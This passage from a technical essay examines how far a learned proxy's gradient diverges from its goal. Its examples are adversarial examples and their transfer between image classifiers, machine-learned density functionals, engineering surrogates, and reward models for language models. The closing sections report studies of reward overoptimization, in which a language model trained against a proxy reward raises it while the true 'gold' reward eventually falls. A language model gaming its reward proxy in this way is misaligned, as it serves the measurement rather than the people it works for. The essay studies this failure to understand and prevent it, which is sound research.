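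Melamed and colleagues also tried smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using MNIST images reduced to 32 directions. The smaller these weights were, the larger the off-data change needed to fool the network. Changes along the data worked about as well as before.

Both remedies flatten the proxy in directions the training data don't cover, but they can't give it the goal's slope there. In the factory with a million settings, flattening would raise the cosine from 0.01 to only 0.10. Still, it stops the optimizer from making long random moves in untested directions.

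### Training the same classifier again

Melamed and Caruana used the randomness to devise a practical test. They proved that if two networks of this kind learn from the same data but start from different random weights, their off-data gradients at the same input have a cosine of at most about 1/√ℓ, up to a constant, where ℓ is the number of off-data directions. Each film review in their dataset is a list of 32,000 numbers, and about 6,000 directions account for essentially all the variance. That leaves about 26,000 off-data directions, so 1/√ℓ is about 0.006.

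To explain why a classifier had judged a review negative, researchers trained several more copies of it and compared the copies' gradients word by word. They discarded words with unusually long gradients, then kept those on which the copies agreed most. For one negative review, the remaining words included parts of "poor story" and "impossible plot", while the words with the longest gradients were neutral. The evidence consists of a few examples from film reviews and malicious computer scripts.

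The same test would work for a learned proxy without measuring the goal. Any part of the gradient that changes between training runs on the same data did not come from the data. Averaging the gradients of 100 copies would also make an independent random part ten times shorter and leave the shared part unchanged. However, the copies can agree and still be wrong, because copies trained on the same misleading examples tend to make the same mistakes.

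### Image classifiers and the dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training creates steep off-data slopes, so these need not be left over from the random initialization. Natural images lie on or near a curved surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. On this account, the boundary between two of a classifier's answers first moves very close to the whole surface, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep slopes perpendicular to the surface make this easier because they allow the dimples to be shallow.

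To test the idea, Shamir and colleagues estimated the directions of the surface around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then made adversarial changes to images from MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and split each change into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the classifier's answer, while the part along the surface had almost no effect.

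To a human eye, however, the perpendicular part looked like noise, while the part along the surface began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2. When the aim was to turn a plane into a ship, the part along the surface turned the grass around the plane blue, like the sea. So an optimizer that raises the score for "ship" moves almost perpendicular to the changes that would make the picture look like a ship. Shamir and colleagues also searched for adversarial changes in only one kind of direction at a time. To fool the classifier, perpendicular changes needed to be only slightly larger than unrestricted ones, while changes along the surface had to be much larger.

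However, the perpendicular slopes of different networks are not independent random directions. Adversarial changes made for one classifier often fool others with different designs, starting weights and training images. Shamir and colleagues call this the main open problem for their model. It is also a problem for premise 2, because if the networks' gradients were random and independent, a change made for one network would have almost no effect on another.

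A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identified seven directions, out of 784, to which a network responds most strongly. Removing those seven from adversarial changes eliminated about two thirds of the changes' effect, while removing seven random directions made almost no difference.

### How far real training departs from the theorem

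The theorem by Melamed and colleagues assumes that only the first layer learns and that the data are exactly flat. The first assumption matters less than it seems, because even if the later layers of a fully connected network also learn, the updates to the first layer's weight vectors are still combinations of training inputs. The off-data parts of those vectors therefore keep their random starting values. Training the later layers changes how these random parts are combined, which changes the length of the off-data gradient but leaves its direction random. In small experiments that trained every layer, Melamed and colleagues again found the boundary close to the data in off-data directions.

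The argument requires plain gradient steps, because an optimizer that rescales each weight's update separately can push weights out of the data subspace. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights to every patch of an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) covers these networks, but with random weights rather than trained ones.

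Flatness is the more serious assumption. The 2,974 weaker directions in CIFAR10 still carry 10% of the variance, and training changes the weights in any direction where the data vary, though slowly if the variance is small. In a linear model trained on squared error, the fraction of the random starting error left after t steps is (1 − ησ²)ᵗ, where η is the step size and σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. The step size can't be much larger than 1 divided by the largest variance, or training becomes unstable. At that step size, a direction with a ten-thousandth of the largest variance keeps about 90% of its starting error after 1,000 steps, and removing 90% of the error takes about 23,000 steps.

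Haldar, Xing and colleagues prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) that learning is slow in this way for logistic regression and for two-layer linear networks. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but hummingbirds overlap with large insects, so the classifier also needs a feature that varies little, such as whether the animal has a beak. Gradient descent learns to use this second feature much more slowly than wing length.

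Accuracy does not measure how far this slow learning has progressed. In one illustration from Haldar and colleagues, a neural network classified all training and test points correctly after 100 passes through the data, yet its boundary kept moving and became more robust with further training. Very long training improved robustness a great deal, and so did second-order methods, which use curvature to take longer steps in flat directions. They also point out that removing the low-variance directions from the data has not made classifiers robust in practice, which it should have done if those directions were the whole problem.

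Real data also lie on curved surfaces. A direction perpendicular to the surface of images at one point may lie along the surface somewhere else, so examples there can still shape the slope in that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data as an open problem. Anders and colleagues had proved that a model's slopes in directions off a curved surface can be almost anything, but *How to track your tangent space* (2026) stresses that trained networks do not use all of this freedom, because regularization and the limits of what a network can represent constrain the slopes. In its experiments, the off-surface part was "highly informative".

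Premise 2 therefore describes directions in which the data barely vary well when training has been short, but it poorly describes the most sensitive directions of image classifiers, which different networks partly share.

### Learning the energy of electrons

Physicists had the same problem when they used a learned proxy to search for a system's best configuration. Their case is unusually informative because they could calculate the goal's true gradient and compare the proxy's gradient with it.

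Chemists want to know the lowest energy that a molecule's electrons can have. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that one can in principle find it from the electron density alone, meaning how densely the electrons are distributed at each point in space. The correct density is the one with the lowest total energy. Nobody knows a usable exact formula for computing the kinetic part of that energy from the density. The standard method avoids the problem by calculating a separate wave function for each electron, but its computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons. A learned formula would be far faster. In the terms used so far, the density is the configuration, the true energy is the goal, which one wants to lower, and the learned energy is the proxy.

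Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning*, tried this on one to four non-interacting particles in a one-dimensional box. They used nine numbers to describe the forces on the particles and 500 to describe the density. With 100 training examples for one particle, the model's average error on new densities was 0.15 kcal/mol, out of an average kinetic energy of 3,390 kcal/mol, while a standard formula was off by 217 kcal/mol. Chemists usually regard an error of 1 kcal/mol as accurate enough.

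The model's gradient was still useless. It oscillated wildly around the true one, and more training examples did not help. The method has no random starting weights that could explain this. It predicts the energy as a weighted sum of a density's similarities to the training densities, with positive and negative weights of around a million. Fitting the examples makes these huge terms nearly cancel in the energy, but nothing makes their slopes cancel in directions away from the data.

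*Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (Li, Snyder and colleagues, 2016) attributes the noise in the gradient to directions the training data don't cover. Since nine numbers determine the forces, the training densities lie on a surface with at most nine dimensions in a space of 500. They show how the energy changes along this surface, but not in the hundreds of other directions. Each of those directions contributes an error to the gradient, and the errors add up. Plain gradient descent left the region of realistic densities within a few steps, and the model's predictions outside it were worthless.

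Snyder and colleagues discarded the part of the gradient that the data could not support. At each step, they took the 30 training densities closest to the current one and found the five directions that best captured how those densities differed from it. They then followed only the gradient's projection onto those directions. For one particle, the five directions kept 99.98% of the local variation. After projection, the model's gradient agreed very well with the true one.

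| Particles | Average error on the exact density (kcal/mol) | Average error after projected descent (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

The search worked, but it made the errors about 7 to 20 times larger, and only the systems with three and four particles stayed within 1 kcal/mol. Some loss of accuracy is normal when any approximate energy is used to find the density. When Li and colleagues used the standard formula this way, its error for one particle rose from 217 to 1,903. With an improved projection and 150 training densities, they reduced the learned model's error after descent to 0.81 for one particle.

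The number of directions one can trust depends on the amount of training data. With 40 training densities and 20 neighbours, every search Li and colleagues ran using four directions converged, with an average error of 15 kcal/mol. Adding a fifth direction raised the error to 130 kcal/mol, and only 27% of searches converged. With 100 training densities, five directions worked, with an error of 1.3 kcal/mol.

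Linear projection also stops working when the data follow too sharp a curve. In *Orbital-free Bond Breaking via Machine Learning*, Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2013) modelled a two-atom molecule as its atoms move apart. Only the distance between the atoms varies, so the densities lie along a single curve. The model's gradient again looked nothing like the true one until they projected both onto the data. Linear projection gave inaccurate densities, so they used a nonlinear method that follows the curve. With ten training densities and two electrons, the average energy error was 0.13 kcal/mol on exact densities and 0.93 kcal/mol on densities found by gradient descent.

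Projection works in these cases because the right answer is known to lie on the same surface as the training data. The nail factory's managers don't know whether this is true of the best configuration. If they follow only the directions in which past configurations varied, they avoid the random part of the proxy's gradient, but they will never find a better configuration that differs from the old ones in a new way.

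### Better networks and broader data

More powerful models alone did not remove the noise. In *Deep learning density functionals for gradient descent optimization*, Costa, Scriva and colleagues (2022) trained deep networks on more than 100,000 examples of single atoms in random light patterns. The standard networks explained over 99.99% of the variance in kinetic energy, but after 10,000 steps of descent they produced unphysical densities, often with energies far below the true minimum. A network that averaged the outputs of many parallel channels was slightly less accurate on the exact densities, but its energy error after 10,000 steps was about 0.2%. Across the five networks tested, accuracy on exact densities did not predict success under descent.

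Work since 2025 has mostly tried to fix the lack of data in most directions. Remme, Kaczun and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Accurate Orbital-Free DFT Powered by Machine Learning*, started from an earlier model for real molecules. That model predicted energies well, but its search drifted to unphysical densities, so users had to pick a point partway through as the answer. Its training densities were mostly very close to the correct ones. Remme and colleagues produced a much wider range of densities by randomly disturbing the forces while generating training examples, and they trained on slopes as well as energies. The search then converged for all of the roughly 13,000 small test molecules without any projection onto data directions. The average error was 0.64 millihartree (about 0.4 kcal/mol), compared with 1.37 millihartree for the earlier model.

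On larger, drug-like molecules, the search also settled every time, but the average error was 22 thousandths of a hartree, somewhat worse than the earlier model's 18. The three largest errors all involved a chemical group that appeared in only one training molecule. The broader data had fixed the problem in the directions they covered, and it now occurred in directions still missing from the training set.

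Optimization also adds less error than it used to. In the 2011 experiment, searching for the density made errors up to 20 times larger. *All-electron machine-learned orbital-free density functional for periodic CHNO systems* (2026) reports an average error of 1.61 thousandths of a hartree per repeating cell on reference densities, and essentially the same accuracy on densities found by searching with the model.

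Training on slopes is not always enough. *Self-consistent orbital-free nuclear density functional theory* (2026) describes a model of atomic nuclei that was fitted using slopes but still had an instability, which emptied the centre of the nucleus during the search. Extra smoothing of the gradient did not help. The instability disappeared only after the researchers added a penalty that controlled how the energy rose along selected paths, which they could do because they had already seen where the search went wrong.

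## What angles have been measured between learned models and their targets?

The physicists could check their proxy's gradient because they could calculate the true energy. For most goals, nobody can compute the true gradient, such as how a person's judgement of a photograph changes with each of its 150,528 pixel values. Researchers have therefore mostly measured the angle between two learned models, using one as a stand-in for the goal.

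### Five classifiers of the same photographs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made an early measurement on large networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*. They used five networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three were versions of ResNet, and the other two were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each of 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, they calculated the direction of pixel change that raises each network's error fastest.

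The average cosine between two networks' gradients was 0.03 or 0.04 for a pair of ResNets, 0.02 for VGG-16 paired with any of the other networks, and 0.01 for GoogLeNet paired with a ResNet. These cosines correspond to angles of about 88 to 89 degrees, and Liu and colleagues described the gradients as orthogonal.

However, they are not random relative to each other. In 150,528 dimensions, the typical size of a random cosine is 0.0026. Random cosines are negative half the time, so their average over 100 photographs would typically be about 0.00026 from zero. The measured averages are roughly 40 to 150 times that size, and all ten are positive.

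Gradients concentrate in some parts and patterns of a photograph, so its 150,528 dimensions may not be independent. That would make chance cosines larger, but it would not make their average positive. Even with an effective dimension of 400, an average of 0.01 over 100 photographs would be two standard errors above zero, and 0.04 would be eight. So the networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular, as expected of random directions under premise 3, but premise 2 is false for them.

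### Small cosines and large steps

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens to the other networks when an optimizer follows one network's gradient. They measured the size of a change as its root mean square over all pixel values, on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| Change to the photographs | Size | Accuracy of the network it was made for | Accuracy of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change found by optimization | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% | 84% to 100% |
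| One long step along the gradient | about 23.5 | 1% to 5% | 7% to 25% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 67% to 86% for all five networks | |

In the first row, a small change that completely defeats one network hardly affects the others, as near-orthogonality predicts. The second row seems to contradict this, because a single step almost perpendicular to the other networks' gradients cut their accuracy from 100% to 25% or less. Noise of the same size, also almost perpendicular to every network's gradient, reduced accuracy far less.

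The slope accounts for some of this. At a cosine of 0.02, a step of size 23.5 along one network's gradient has the same first-order effect on a second network as a step of size 0.47 along the second network's own gradient. Changes of 1.2 to 1.6 were enough to fool a network every time, so 0.47 is not negligible. But pairs with larger cosines don't consistently affect each other more, as they should if the slope were the main cause. A step along VGG-16's gradient left GoogLeNet with 7% accuracy at a cosine of 0.02, while a step along ResNet-101's gradient left ResNet-152 with 19% at a cosine of 0.04. Random noise also hurt GoogLeNet more than any other network, so the differences partly reflect how fragile each network is.

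Curvature may explain how a tiny average cosine can go with a large shared effect, though the evidence here comes from only one photograph, of an anemone fish. Liu and colleagues moved the image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, and recorded where each of five networks stopped giving the right answer. All five failed sooner along the gradient than along the random direction. This was true even when the image moved backwards along the gradient, which at first makes VGG-16 more confident of the right answer. Reversing a step reverses its first-order effect but leaves the second-order effect, ½s²uᵀHu, unchanged. So the networks seem to be sensitive to some of the same directions while often disagreeing about which way along them increases the loss.

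A measured cosine of 0.02 is little help in predicting what a long step will do when optimizing a proxy. If the goal is sensitive to the same directions as the proxy, a long step can do much more damage than a random one of the same length.

### Raising a chosen score

Lowering accuracy is an easy test because any of 999 wrong answers counts. Optimizing a proxy is more like trying to make a photograph score highly for one chosen category. Liu and colleagues also tested this by picking a category unrelated to each photograph and changing the pixels until one network chose it. They succeeded every time with changes of about size 23, but the other networks assigned the new label to only 0% to 4% of the photographs. When the changes were increased to about size 31, the range was still only 0% to 5%.

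The optimizer had thus raised the proxy as far as needed but barely changed the other network's score for the same category, although the loss of confidence in the original answer carried over easily. This asymmetry should be expected when a network's confidence in the right answer is near its peak, because that confidence can fall in many ways, few of which lead to one particular alternative.

Optimizing against four networks at once worked much better. With changes of about size 30, the fifth network, which played no part in the optimization, chose the intended category for 11% to 46% of the photographs. The geometry of the first step accounts for only a little of this. If k gradients are equally long and every pair has cosine c, the cosine between their average and another such gradient is

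c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c).

Averaging four networks only doubles the cosine, from 0.03 to 0.06, so the rest of the improvement must come from later steps. Over 100 steps, an optimizer that has to satisfy all four networks can't rely on quirks that only one of them has.

### What a second classifier can stand in for

These figures are cosines between two networks, not between a classifier and the goal it was trained for. The second network is also a learned proxy for human judgement, and its errors can make the cosine misleadingly high or low.

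If each network's gradient has cosine c with the gradient of human judgement, and the rest of each gradient is unrelated error, then the two networks' gradients have cosine c² with each other. The same relation holds for two noisy estimates of one policy gradient. A measured cosine of 0.01 between the networks would therefore imply a cosine of 0.1 between each network and human judgement, and 0.04 would imply 0.2. Two proxies can thus be much closer to perpendicular to each other than either is to the goal.

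The networks learned from the same photographs and may share mistakes, so part of their small agreement may have nothing to do with the goal. The results for long steps suggest that they do share mistakes. Grain of size 23 is easy to see, but most people would still recognize the subject, so human judgement changes little while all five networks fail. When two networks both got an altered photograph wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. For steps along VGG-16's gradient, this happened in 13% to 35% of such cases, compared with about 0.1% if they had picked among the wrong categories at random. Some of this is because networks favour certain answers for grainy images ("jigsaw puzzle" was the most common in a related test), but that preference is itself a shared mistake.

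### Newer measurements on vision models

Low cosines may come partly from fine ripples in each network's error, which can turn its gradient between nearly identical images. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared a network's gradient at an ImageNet photograph with its gradient after randomly changing each pixel value by about one unit, too little to see. The average cosine was 0.64 (about 50 degrees) for a ResNet-50 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 across eight ordinary networks.

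But this noise cannot explain angles of 88 degrees. For the ResNet-50, Jiang and Chen found that the steady part of the gradient and the part that varies from point to point contribute equally to its squared length. If two such networks have unrelated noise, averaging each gradient over a tiny neighbourhood would only raise the cosine between them from 0.03 to 0.06. Most of the disagreement between networks must therefore be in the steady parts of their gradients. One possible cause is off-data slopes left over from training.

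Networks trained to resist adversarial changes have far steadier gradients. The cosine between their gradients before and after the same tiny change was 0.98 or higher. But steady gradients are not necessarily similar to those of other networks. Jiang and Chen trained ResNet-50s to resist increasingly large changes, then used each one to make changes intended to fool Swin-B, an ordinary network of a different design. These changes succeeded 41% of the time when made with an ordinary ResNet-50, 88% with the one trained to resist the smallest changes, and 44% with the one trained to resist the largest.

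Hardened networks may instead share weaknesses with one another. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared 13 attack methods and found that attacks on hardened networks succeeded 6.5 percentage points more often, on average, when the attacker also started from a hardened network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that the gradients of hardened networks are close to zero at many pixels. Their effective dimension is therefore well below the number of pixels, so cosines for these networks should be compared with a chance level higher than 1/√n.

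*FlyHack* (2026) examined 50 simulations of a fly's visual system with connections based on a wiring map of real neurons. Their gradients had an average cosine of 0.14 with one another. The average was −0.08 for pairs of ordinary image networks that had the same size but different random starting weights. Yet when input changes were limited to a fixed size, those made for one ordinary network fooled the other in its pair half the time, compared with 61% for the fly models. The figures for ordinary networks come from only three pairs, so the exact values mean little. They are still consistent with the anemone fish example, and they show that two networks can fail together even if their gradients point, on average, slightly away from each other.

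### Surrogates for engineering designs

In offline design optimization, engineers have records of past designs and how well they performed, but cannot test new ones. They fit a model, called a surrogate, to the records and follow its gradient toward a better design. Their situation is like the nail factory's, except that the proxy is learned. Researchers can measure the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the goal's gradient if they choose a goal with a known formula and fit the surrogate without using that formula.

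In *Offline Stochastic Optimization of Black-Box Objective Functions*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted neural networks to noisy data from a range of test functions and engineering problems. A typical dataset had 128 examples, and the variance of the noise was twice the mean square of the goal's values. At 100 points during each network's training, they compared its gradient with the goal's true gradient at 1,000 random designs. They repeated this with 50 datasets for each problem.

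On every problem with few examples, the cosine was good only briefly during training and then fell quickly. By then the network was fitting the noise, which requires steep slopes between neighbouring examples. The training error kept improving while the gradient got worse, so an engineer without access to the true gradient would not have known when to stop.

The surrogates were still somewhat useful. Dong and colleagues scored each method by how far its designs fell short of the best value, as a fraction of that value. On Trid, a bowl-shaped test function, the shortfall was 0.86 for random designs and 0.10 for designs found with the surrogate. When the goal was itself a small neural network, the surrogate barely helped, reducing the shortfall from 1.09 to 1.01.

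These experiments show that a surrogate's gradient can deteriorate even without high dimensionality. They provide no evidence about high dimensions, since most of the test functions had only three adjustable numbers, and random directions in three dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.58.

More data narrowed the gap between the plain surrogate and methods that learn the gradient directly. Dong and colleagues also offer a theorem that the surrogate's average gradient error goes to zero as the number of examples grows, but it needs a stronger assumption than the one they state. Their proof shows that the errors in the surrogate's values vanish, then swaps the order of two limits to conclude that the errors in its slopes vanish too. Because of the fine ripples described earlier, that conclusion doesn't follow unless the surrogate's curvature is also bounded, a condition real networks may well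 meet.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide for reward models

A reward model is a learned proxy that scores a language model's answers in place of a human. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, which is the share of pairs of answers that the reward model ranks in the same order as the goal does. Accuracy is a poor guide to the angle between the proxy and goal gradients because it depends only on the order of the scores, while the gradient also depends on how far apart they are.

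Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a prompt. In the simplest case, in which making one answer more likely has no effect on the others, the cosine between the gradients of two rewards is the correlation between their scores. Consider one goal and two reward models:

| | Scores of the eight answers, in the goal's order | Accuracy | Cosine with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | | |
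| Reward model A | 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0 | 100% | 0.21 |
| Reward model B | 1, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 25% | 0.99 |

Reward model A ranks every pair correctly, but its gradient is 78 degrees from the goal's. Training on it mainly teaches the language model to avoid the worst answer, while the goal depends almost entirely on producing the best one. Reward model B ranks three quarters of the pairs incorrectly, but its gradient is nearly right because those pairs have little effect on it.

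The mismatch can get worse with more answers. Suppose one of m answers scores well above the rest under the goal, and one scores well below the rest under a perfectly accurate reward model. The cosine then approaches 1/(m − 1) as the other score differences shrink. For 64 answers that is 0.016, or 89 degrees. So a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be nearly orthogonal to the goal, and neither randomness nor the number of weights is the cause. Perfect accuracy does guarantee in this simplest case that the cosine is not negative, since two sets of scores in the same order can't be negatively correlated.

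Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a related result about the length of the gradient. If a reward model's scores have low variance over the answers that the language model is likely to give, the gradient is short and the higher derivatives are small, so the expected reward stays nearly flat for some distance around the starting point. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so making the variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the goal as well as to the proxy.

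Training on an accurate reward model can still be slow, because the model can rank all the likely answers correctly yet give them almost the same score. Razin and colleagues studied a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. They proved that training it on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can improve performance on the goal quickly if it scores a single good answer much higher than the rest. They also proved that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly.

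A flat landscape is a different problem from a perpendicular gradient. Dividing every score by 100 makes the gradient 100 times shorter without changing its direction. Training methods such as GRPO undo this shrinkage by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. They cannot fix the problem in reward model A, whose scores already vary exactly as much as the goal's.

With plain gradient steps, the goal rises at a rate proportional to |∇P| cos θ, so a longer gradient can make up for a worse angle. This may explain a surprising result in experiments by Razin and colleagues, who used one strong reward model as the goal and trained five others to imitate it on different mixtures of examples. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the goal's scores together. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion weights on each.

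| Reward used for training | Variance of its scores | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| The goal itself | 0.26 | 100% |
| The goal with its scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the goal considerably more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the goal faster than training on the goal itself. If gradient length is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, the first reward model in the table has a gradient 1.57 times as long as the goal's, so any cosine above 0.64 would be enough to produce this faster rise. With longer training, however, the goal plateaued earlier under the learned reward models than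 when trained on directly, and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the rise in the goal was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 for a measure that averaged variance with accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold generally. In a further experiment with four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance had the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark. It produced the largest rise in its own scores for every language model tested, but not in the goal. The best reward model for raising the goal also depended on the language model being trained.

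### Correlation between proxy and expert advantages

A better statistic would compare the scores themselves. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive one from the slope of the goal. Suppose a training step makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage (its relative score) under the proxy. The expected score from an expert then changes by about

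η × average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage),

where η is the size of the step and the average runs over prompts and answers. Scaling both sets of scores to the same spread within each prompt turns this into the correlation between expert and proxy advantages, averaged over prompts. It is the cosine from the simplest case above, and it requires no access to the model's weights. It does require expert scores, and Ye and Benton found that they needed roughly a thousand to measure it cleanly.

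The experiments covered two settings, with a stronger language model in the role of the human expert. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, learned to write short stories, and another copy of it acted as the proxy by grading them. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment. The proxies' scores correlated positively with the expert's from the start, so their gradients were not behaving like random directions. Training on the proxies' scores raised the expert's score at first, but the expert's score began to fall within a few hundred steps.

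The correlation was most useful for choosing between similar proxies. Ye and Benton wrote many different grading instructions for the same proxy, and those with a higher initial correlation usually led to better stories. The correlation was less reliable across different kinds of proxy. Giving the proxy a few examples of the expert's grading could also produce a high correlation, but the expert's score then began to fall sooner than with written grading criteria.

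What the proxy learned from the expert also made a large difference. Ye and Benton trained one Qwen3-8B proxy to reproduce the expert's full written critiques and scores, and another, on the same amount of data, to predict only the scores. They updated both with fresh expert grades during training. With the first proxy, the stories improved as much as when the expert graded everything, even though updates were 800 training steps apart. With the scores-only proxy, the expert's score began to fall within 200 steps of every update. Although each update sharply raised this proxy's correlation with the expert on the current stories, a good correlation at the start of a round did not mean that the proxy could withstand 200 steps of optimization. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but this failure recurred in every round.

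They also checked the first-order prediction directly. At each training step, they estimated the gradient of the expert's score by using the expert's grades in place of the proxy's, then multiplied it by the change in the weights. The running sum of these predictions should track the expert's score, but the predictions were overwhelmingly positive even while the score was falling. At one point where the score dropped sharply, the prediction had the right sign but was much too small.

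Ye and Benton suggest that losses come more suddenly than gains, because a story can collapse into incoherence or run on far too long. A slope measured before such a collapse would not reveal it. The estimated dot product may also be biased. If both gradients come from the same small batch of stories, they share sampling noise, which makes the estimate too large on average when the two graders tend to agree. Estimating the gradients from separate batches would remove this bias but would not prevent the sudden collapses.

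## How does the angle change as a proxy is optimized further?

An angle measured before training describes only the first step. Ye and Benton's proxies, for instance, helped at first but began to do harm within a few hundred steps. The cosine can change because the gradients of the proxy and the goal vary from point to point. The optimizer can also reach a limit on what it can do and have to change direction.

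### A path that bends at a wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, explains what happens when the optimizer has to change direction. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later occasions. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of occupancy measures. The possible occupancy measures fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same situation.

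Suppose the nail factory makes small nails on 60% of days and large nails on 40%, and each day the workers work either fast or carefully. Let x be the percentage of all days on which they make small nails fast, and y the percentage on which they make large nails fast. Every policy is a point in a rectangle, with x between 0 and 60 and y between 0 and 40. At first the workers toss a coin each morning to decide how to work, which puts them at (30, 20). Each point of x adds 3 to the nail count and 1 to usefulness. Each point of y adds 1 to the count but subtracts 2 from usefulness, because large nails made in a hurry bend. So ∇P = (3, 1) and ∇G = (1, −2), and the angle between them is 82 degrees (cosine 0.14).

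Following the nail count's gradient takes the factory from (30, 20) to (60, 30), where it has no careful small-nail days left to speed up. This raises the count by 100 and usefulness by 10. The factory can then raise the count further only by speeding up work on large nails, which moves it along the wall of the rectangle to the corner at (60, 40). The count rises by another 10, but usefulness falls by 20, to 10 below where it began. Both gradients stay the same, but the angle between the direction of travel and the goal's gradient increases from 82 to 153 degrees.

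The initial angle does not settle what happens at the wall. If the goal's gradient were (−0.4, 2.2), its cosine with the proxy's would again be 0.14 and the first leg would again add 10 to usefulness, but the second would add 22 more. A wall can make the goal fall only if the angle between proxy and goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the wall, which is 18 degrees here. A proxy that is 82 degrees from the goal is vulnerable to almost any wall. One that is 10 degrees away is vulnerable only to walls that it meets nearly head-on. (The budget in Neth's example of happiness and beauty is a curved wall of this kind.)

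Walls also slow the proxy's rise. In the factory, the count rises by 3.2 per unit of distance on the first leg and by 1 on the second. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on a path of steepest ascent through such a solid, the proxy never rises faster on a later leg than on an earlier one. The later legs therefore lie at wider angles to the proxy's gradient, which makes them more likely to harm the goal.

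To see how often this happens, they simulated small worlds, such as grids to cross, cliffs to avoid and branching trees of choices. In each world they drew two rewards at random and mixed them in different proportions to get ten proxies at various angles to the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. That share depends on the choice of worlds and mixtures, so it is not an estimate for real systems. Proxies at wider angles had larger drops, which tended to begin earlier. The number of situations, which largely determines the number of dimensions, had no significant effect on the size of the drop.

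The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the developers know that the proxy is at most θ degrees from the goal, then a leg within 90° − θ of the proxy's gradient cannot lower any goal in that range, while a leg further from the gradient lowers at least one such goal. So the developers should stop when the proxy's rise per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its full steepness. In the factory, θ is 82° and sin θ is 0.99. The proxy rises at only 0.32 of its full steepness on the second leg, so the developers should stop at the wall, just before usefulness falls.

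In the simulations, this rule prevented every drop, but it also reduced the true reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the type of world, because it guards against the worst goal that θ allows. With the goal gradient (−0.4, 2.2), for example, the factory would have stopped unnecessarily and lost 22 points of usefulness. If the true angle is wider than the developers assumed, the rule may fail to prevent a drop. For a proxy at 89.4 degrees, the typical random angle in the factory with 10,000 settings, the rule allows the path to bend by only 0.6 degrees, so the optimizer would have to stop at practically the first wall.

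### Gold reward rises, then falls

Researchers cannot list the occupancy measure of a modern language model, but they can track a stand-in for the goal while the model trains on a proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion weights in place of a human and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against these proxies.

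They measured how far a language model had moved by its KL divergence from the original, written K. To compute K, take the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the original's, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's answers. For small changes, K grows as the square of the change in behaviour, so its square root, d = √K, is a better measure of distance.

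With best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold reward followed

gold reward = d(α − βd).

With reinforcement learning it followed

gold reward = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

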